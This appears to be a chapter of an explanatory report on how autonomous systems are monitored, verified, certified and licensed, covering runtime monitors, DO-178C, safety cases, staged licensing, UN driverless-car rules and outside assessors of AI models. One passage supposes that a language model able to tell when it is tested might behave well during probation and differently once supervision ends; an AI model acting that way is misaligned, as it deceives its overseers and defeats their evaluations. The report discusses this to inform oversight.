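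The right balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds.

### When there is no safe fallback

The Simplex rule needs a recoverable set, and some situations do not have one. A car can usually stop safely, but not on a level crossing. An aircraft can circle only until it runs out of fuel. Auto GCAS does not act during landing, when the aircraft must approach the ground, or during in-flight refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a collision. If the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery manoeuvre, the system can only warn the pilot.

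Sometimes the only safe fallback is to complete the task. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) describes how an automatic system took control of a twin-engine Beechcraft in Colorado and landed it after the pilots reported losing cabin pressure. It was the first time such a system had landed an aircraft in a real emergency. A backup that lands an aircraft must do much more than one that only pulls up, so it is harder to verify.

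Two backups can also conflict. For example, an uncrewed aircraft may be about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. One experimental design that Hobbs and colleagues describe responds to the more critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft may climb away from the ground and cross the boundary. A single backup that accounts for both limits might find a path that stays within them, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. The Air Force has been working on a combined backup of this kind for fighters, which according to Air Combat Command would join Auto GCAS with a system that prevents mid-air collisions.

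A fallback that is safe for one machine may not be safe when many use it at once. Stopping to request help worked for a single Waymo car, but not when hundreds did it during the San Francisco power cut.

### Hazards that no monitor measures

A monitor checks only for the dangers that engineers specified. The stopping-distance monitor would not prevent a car from passing a school bus with its stop arm out, because the lane beside the bus may be clear. It would also let the car enter a closed freeway lane, at least until a worker or machine was in the way. Engineers could add a rule for each case, but the monitor would then have to recognise stop arms and cones, which would make it more complex and dependent on the same kind of perception as the system it guards. Defense Innovation Marketplace warns that hidden assumptions may cause more trouble than anything the engineers explicitly checked.

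Some harms cannot be expressed as a distance or a speed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes DAISY, a prototype that helps staff in hospital emergency departments decide what each patient needs. Its main hazards include a wrong diagnosis and an unsuitable referral. A monitor could reject an impossible heart rate, but it could not detect a plausible but wrong diagnosis unless it could diagnose the patient better than DAISY does. It would also have no threshold, like the 43 metres, at which to step in. DAISY's designers leave the final judgement to a clinician, so the safeguard is human supervision instead of a verified backup.

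### Why the Advisory Board wanted more than limiters

A simple limiter acts only at a preset bound, so one set at 20 m/s would let a car drive into a wall at 19 m/s. The Simplex monitor is better because its limit depends on speed and distance, but someone must still define the danger in advance and measure it correctly.

The USAF Scientific Advisory Board asked for methods "beyond simple run-time limiters" for systems that combine many inputs and make interdependent decisions. In such a system, every measured value can stay within its bound while the combination is dangerous. False data from an adversary could also cause errors in both the limiter and the system it guards. The Board therefore wanted software architectures that make logic errors easier to detect, and an assessment of how well any improvement would withstand an adversary's countermeasures.

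### Modular design and the debris-removal robot

Dividing a system into modules makes errors easier to detect because monitors can check what passes between the modules. If one large network turns camera images directly into movements, a monitor can check only the images and the movements. With separate modules to filter the image, choose a target and move the arm, it can also check the filtered image and the chosen target before the next module uses them. An alarm then also shows engineers where to start looking for the fault.

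Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, tried this on an existing system for clearing debris from orbit. A spacecraft with a robotic arm photographs a piece of debris, finds the best place to grip its motor nozzle, takes hold and pulls it closer. The researchers first drew up a model of the components and the data that pass between them. They then wrote 20 requirements, such as these:

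| Part of the system | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Camera | Stay at least 0.5 m from the debris and return an image that is not empty |
| Image filter | Return an image that is not empty and has no more points than the original |
| Grasp finder | Return the best place to grip, or an error message if there is none |
| Gripper | Touch the debris only at the chosen place and apply a force of 180 newtons |
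| Whole spacecraft | Pull the debris between 0.3 and 0.5 m, without colliding with it |

The researchers used a proof tool to verify the software components and generated monitors for some of the requirements. They had to reorganise the original program slightly to verify it in more detail and attach the monitors. They credit the system's modular design with simplifying this work, which is usually complex once a system is finished.

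A formal requirement may not mean what its writers intended. The English version of one of the 20 requirements is that the grasp finder must generate "several candidate grasping points". The formal version requires only that the number of candidates be at least zero. Even an empty list satisfies this, so a monitor that checked the formal version could never raise an alarm.

The researchers tested the monitors by introducing faults, and the monitors detected them. This is evidence that the monitors worked, but because the researchers chose the faults, the test cannot show how many unexpected faults the monitors would catch. After a monitor detects a fault, the spacecraft still needs a safe response, such as withdrawing the arm, which may be impossible once the gripper has closed on the debris.

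In the experiments, some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation ran into the limitations of the physical equipment, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Marie Farrell led the study and helped to organise the workshop, so this summary is not an independent check. But the researchers had no reason to exaggerate the finding, since it counts against their own simulation. The finding also affects the Simplex rule, because a monitor that predicts the next state relies on its own small simulation. If the real gripper closes more slowly or less firmly than the simulated one, engineers have to correct the monitor's model before they can rely on its predictions.

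## How autonomous systems are certified without exhaustive verification

Proofs, test records and monitors each cover part of what an autonomous system might do. The certifying authority has to judge whether together they are enough to certify the system, knowing that some faults remain undiscovered.

### What a certificate asserts

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a check by an independent body that a system complies with regulations, the rules a recognised authority makes for safe design and operation. The body usually relies on standards, in which panels of experts explain how developers can demonstrate compliance. Fisher and colleagues call this assessment "legal, rather than scientific".

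An authority certifies a system when it judges, from the evidence it has examined, that the risk is acceptable for a stated use, though the system may still have faults. A certificate for the warehouse robot might allow it to carry up to 50 kilograms while running software version 3.2, in one named building, when trained staff are on shift. If the owner moves the robot to a building with glass doors, the certificate no longer applies.

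A system can also be certified for a use in which it is unsafe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on flights in 2018 and 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software met its requirements, but those requirements allowed one faulty sensor to cause a dive. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had misled the FAA about MCAS, so the FAA had also based its decision on incomplete evidence.

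### How aviation traces software to its requirements

Aircraft makers usually seek approval for software by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard that the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, accept. The standard sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Software that could cause a crash has 71 objectives, and software that could cause only a minor problem has 26.

Developers start with what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for the software, break these into detailed requirements, and write code for each. They record every link and connect each requirement to its tests. A reviewer can follow the links from requirements to code to find missing functions, and from code back to requirements to find code that no requirement covers. Such code might do something unintended, so developers have to justify it or remove it.

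For the most critical software, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the spoilers, panels that help an aircraft slow down after landing, should deploy if there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning, and the throttle is idle. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Throttle idle | Spoilers deploy |
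|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 2 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 1 and 4 only in the throttle. Trying every combination of these three conditions would take eight tests. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but testers may need as few as 11 of them.

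None of this measures how often the software will fail, and DO-178C says its levels should not be treated as failure rates. Authorities rely instead on developers following a disciplined process. Airliners built this way have a very good safety record, although this is partly due to cautious design and trained pilots.

### Where a learned component breaks the chain

If a neural network finds the runway in a camera image, engineers can link the requirement "find the runway from three miles away in daylight" to the network as a whole, but not to individual weights. Tracing code back to requirements therefore no longer reveals behaviour that no requirement calls for.

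Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is little help for a neural network. The program that runs the network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so a single photograph may exercise nearly every line. Coverage would then be almost complete after one test, but it would give no information about how the network handles the next photograph.

Fisher and colleagues add that an authority sometimes needs to know why a system acted as it did. A car may break the speed limit because it has stored the wrong limit, or because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. A better map would fix the first problem, but the second case raises the question of which rules a machine may break, and countries may answer it differently.

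One proposal is to separate a system into three layers, for reactions, rules and principles, and to assess each differently. Engineers might test how quickly a car brakes and prove that it applies a written traffic rule correctly. Someone would still have to decide which principles should guide the car when the rules conflict. The separation helps only if the system has such layers, which a single large network that turns images into steering commands lacks.

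### A small assurance case

When developers cannot trace every behaviour to a requirement, they can instead make an explicit argument that the system is safe. An assurance case sets out the argument and its evidence, and engineers usually call it a safety case when it concerns safety. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition that requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given application and environment.

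Suppose the robot's maker claims that, in one named building, the robot will never leave a fire exit blocked for more than a minute. The maker supports this claim with four subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The map marks every fire exit "keep clear" | A second surveyor checked the map against the building | Somebody may add an exit or edit the map later |
| The parking software never chooses a spot marked "keep clear" | A proof that covers every possible map | The proof assumes that the robot knows where it is |
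| The robot knows its position to within 20 centimetres | 3,000 measured stops without a larger error | The floor was dry every time |
| If the robot breaks down at an exit, staff can move it within a minute | Ten timed drills by the day shift | The night shift has fewer people |

The measured stops address the doubt about the proof but leave a doubt about wet floors. The maker could test the robot on wet floors or ask for a certificate that covers only dry ones, and writing the argument down makes that choice visible.

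It also shows how doubts add up. Suppose reviewers are 95% sure of each subclaim. Their confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%, if the doubts never overlap, and can be no higher than 95%. If the doubts are independent, the figure is

0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 81%

Even if all four subclaims are true, the main claim could still be false. For example, the robot might drop a pallet in front of an exit and drive away. The maker therefore also needs grounds for believing that the subclaims cover every way the robot could block an exit.

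### The University of York's guidance

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published version 1.1 of their guidance in July 2026. It offers reusable patterns for arguments about autonomous systems. The main claim in these arguments is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life. Developers must support this claim both for the conditions the system was designed for and for times when it operates outside them.

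Certifying an autonomous system begins with describing its operating conditions in enough detail to reveal hazards. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose description includes walls and doors but not their materials. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may fail to detect translucent material, so the description would omit an important hazard. The description for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area likewise needs separate entries for children and adults. But each extra detail multiplies the number of combinations to check.

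Developers then look for hazardous scenarios by combining a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the system. For the warehouse robot, one such combination would be full parking bays and a decision to stop at the exit.

The guidance also requires separate arguments for trusting the main documents in the safety case. A list of hazards, for example, needs evidence that it is complete enough. An analyst who had to defend the robot's list might think of the dropped pallet, though no procedure guarantees that they would.

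Version 1.1 mainly revises the verification stage. Developers who rely on tests must show that the system passed, that the tests were sufficient and that the results are trustworthy. Those who rely on a proof must show that the formal statement captures the intent of the safety requirement and that the mathematical model represents the real system well enough. Checking the formal statement against the intent should catch a mistake like the one in the debris-removal study, where "several" gripping points became "at least zero". Hawkins and colleagues recommend using proofs of autonomous systems with caution and combining them with tests.

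The guidance also leaves several hard questions to others. It covers safety work only before a system enters service. It addresses one system at a time, so it would not by itself have led Waymo to consider what hundreds of its cars would do in a power cut. It also assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", but that definition was part of the dispute over school buses.

*Mind the Gaps*, a 2020 paper by Simon Burton and colleagues, describes three problems that good engineering alone cannot solve. The "semantic gap" is the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify. The "responsibility gap" arises when a machine causes harm but nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. The "liability gap" can leave an injured person without a clear way to get compensation. A safety case can reduce the semantic gap by making assumptions explicit,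 but the other two gaps require decisions by lawmakers and courts.

### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away evidence against it. She thinks safety engineers are more useful when they try to show that a system is unsafe.

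A safety case can miss a serious hazard if the people preparing it assume the system is already safe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

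Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping such documents, but wanted them to be shorter. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that people would start by looking for risks. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby similarly propose that developers search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, such as the doubts in the robot's safety case. Developers would then either answer each defeater or justify accepting it.

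This answers Leveson's objection only if somebody has a reason to find serious defeaters. A developer with a deadline could list five weak doubts, refute them all and appear thorough. An independent reviewer whose job is to find flaws in the argument would be more likely to ask about the pallet. Older methods have the same weakness, because an engineer can also complete a checklist without looking for problems. Leveson pointed out that there was little evidence about how well safety cases work in practice. Such evidence would be hard to obtain, because two teams would have to approve similar systems by different methods and then wait years for accidents.

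### Licensing by stages

Licensing lets an authority approve an autonomous system in stages. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) developed this approach at the Institute for Defense Analyses for the US Air Force's research laboratory. People have long earned permission this way. A student pilot flies with an instructor, then alone, and later qualifies to carry passengers or fly in cloud.

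A machine's licence can carry restrictions, just as a driver's licence may require glasses. Tate and colleagues observe that the conditions a proof assumes can readily become such restrictions. If a proof about braking assumes a dry floor, the licence can restrict the machine to dry floors. They also want evidence about how a system reaches its decisions, because a bad procedure can produce a good result.

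The warehouse robot might earn its licence like this, using the 3/*n* rule:

| Stage | What the robot may do | Deliveries without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time at 100 deliveries a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work at night in an empty aisle, with an observer who can stop it | 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 days |
| 2 | Work by day among trained staff | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 days |
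| 3 | Work among visitors too | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 days |

In a staged deployment, the robot meets few people while its failure rate is least certain, and a failure at any stage can send it back to the previous one. Its 300 deliveries in an empty aisle support letting it continue there. But it met no people on those deliveries, so moving it to the day shift requires other evidence that it can detect and avoid them. Each later promotion has the same problem, because it exposes the robot to something it has not encountered before.

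Tate and colleagues expect formal proof to fill much of that gap. In an appendix, James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki call it "the only way to robustly analyze and verify" future autonomous decisions. That claim is too strong for decisions that depend on recognising people, because nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. Hawkins and colleagues' advice to combine proofs with tests suits these decisions better.

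### Where the comparison with people fails

A driving test might cover ten miles. Statistically, ten miles without a serious mistake show only that the driver makes one on fewer than about one mile in four. The examiner can pass the driver anyway because people who can steer, read signs and yield at a junction nearly always have other abilities that the test does not check, such as knowing that a child may follow a ball into the road. Machines do not have the same set of abilities, so a self-driving car might merge perfectly onto a busy freeway and then drive between the cones of a closed lane.

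The threat of losing a licence also gives a human driver a reason to slow down, even when nobody is watching. A car's software has no such reason unless its makers build one in, so the penalty has to influence the company. When California barred Waymo from its freeways, the ban did not make the cars more careful, but it gave the company a strong reason to improve them.

A person's driving licence covers one driver, whereas a licence for driving software may cover thousands of copies with the same fault. However, a company can correct all the copies after one makes a mistake, while a million learner drivers must each be taught separately. An update can also make a machine's past record much less useful as evidence. Tate and colleagues therefore conclude that most systems that keep learning would need continuous certification.

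Driving examiners know that learners may drive unusually carefully during a test. Those who test language models can't assume that a model will exaggerate its good behaviour in the same familiar way. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well throughout every probationary stage and differently once supervision ends.

### Aircraft rules for machine learning

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) is meant to restore traceability by linking requirements to data. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, provided their learned components finish training before approval. The applicant specifies the conditions in which the component will operate, then shows that the training and test data represent them. The applicant must also keep the test data separate, demonstrate that the model performs well on new inputs, and check the model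 again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware.

A reviewer of the runway detector could now ask whether the data include wet runways at dusk, and an engineer could answer by counting images. This check is useful, but it can cover only conditions that somebody has thought to list. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning its guidance into detailed specifications.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes how the agency intends to develop its methods, but sets no standard for learned components to meet. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA plans to begin with low-risk uses, work within existing aviation rules where it can, and build on experience. The agency also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must remain with people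 and organisations.

### The United Nations rules for driverless cars

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, show that its simulators are credible, record safety data in each vehicle and keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

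The rules for automated driving systems depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, cited in the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists some of its general requirements, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft set no numerical performance thresholds.

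This flexibility lets the rules cover very different vehicles, but it leaves much to each authority's judgement. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would count as better than another. One company might compare crash rates and another might compare reactions in selected scenarios, and both could claim to match a careful driver.

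The forum approved two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can order a recall later.

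The version for countries with type approval is not yet in force. Member countries have six months from the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. So it can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected the new rules to apply within about a month.

The other version does not change American law by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that signed the relevant agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting the rules, and must explain in writing if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is hard to write as a standard of that kind. The firm also noted in March 2026 that the country had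 no federal regulation specifically for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), NHTSA has since been considering new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, roadworks and emergency responders.

A company in the United States can therefore put driverless cars on the road without a federal authority first accepting its safety case, though states may require permits. NHTSA, like the public, learns about many faults from how the cars behave in traffic. Type approval lets an authority object earlier, but a reviewer reading a safety case in 2025 might still have missed the conflict that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses.

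### US policy on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense sets its rules for autonomous weapons in *Directive 3000.09* (2023). Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve every shot. The directive requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask for further instructions. The weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

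Senior officials in the US Department of Defense review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. They check the evidence that the weapon will work as intended and that its makers have reduced the chance of unintended engagements. Because the department both buys and approves the weapons, this review is less independent than certification by an outside authority. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

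Some weapons need no such review, including supervised systems that defend bases against sudden missile attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify for this exemption. The exemption makes practical sense because an incoming missile may leave no time for individual decisions. But the Patriot's errors in 2003 happened during this kind of work, and the exemption relies on ordinary testing, training and command to prevent them.

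### Outside assessors for AI models

AI companies usually decide for themselves whether a model is ready for release. They choose the tests, set the standard and judge the result. Such tests can lead a company to hold back a bad model, but when a model passes, outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding the standard was.

Outside groups also test some models, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These groups have less stake in the result than the developer does, but they usually see only what the developer chooses to show them.

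An assessor based inside the company could see more, such as results from models the company never releases. It could also follow a model as it changes, whereas a certificate records one decision. Regulators already station examiners inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. METR, by contrast, can publish a warning but cannot stop a release, and its access depends on an agreement with the company it assesses.

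Outside assessors of general AI agents also have no common standard to apply and no stated use to approve. An aviation authority can approve a runway detector for daylight landings, but a general AI agent may both write software and handle someone's bank account, and a favourable report on one task does not justify approving it for the other. An operator could seek approval only for a particular job with particular tools, such as comparing hotels without access to passport details. The evidence would then have to cover the whole arrangement, including the agent's permissions and what happens when it makes a mistake.

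Governments have some power over general-purpose AI models after release. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, but it does not certify each model before people use it.
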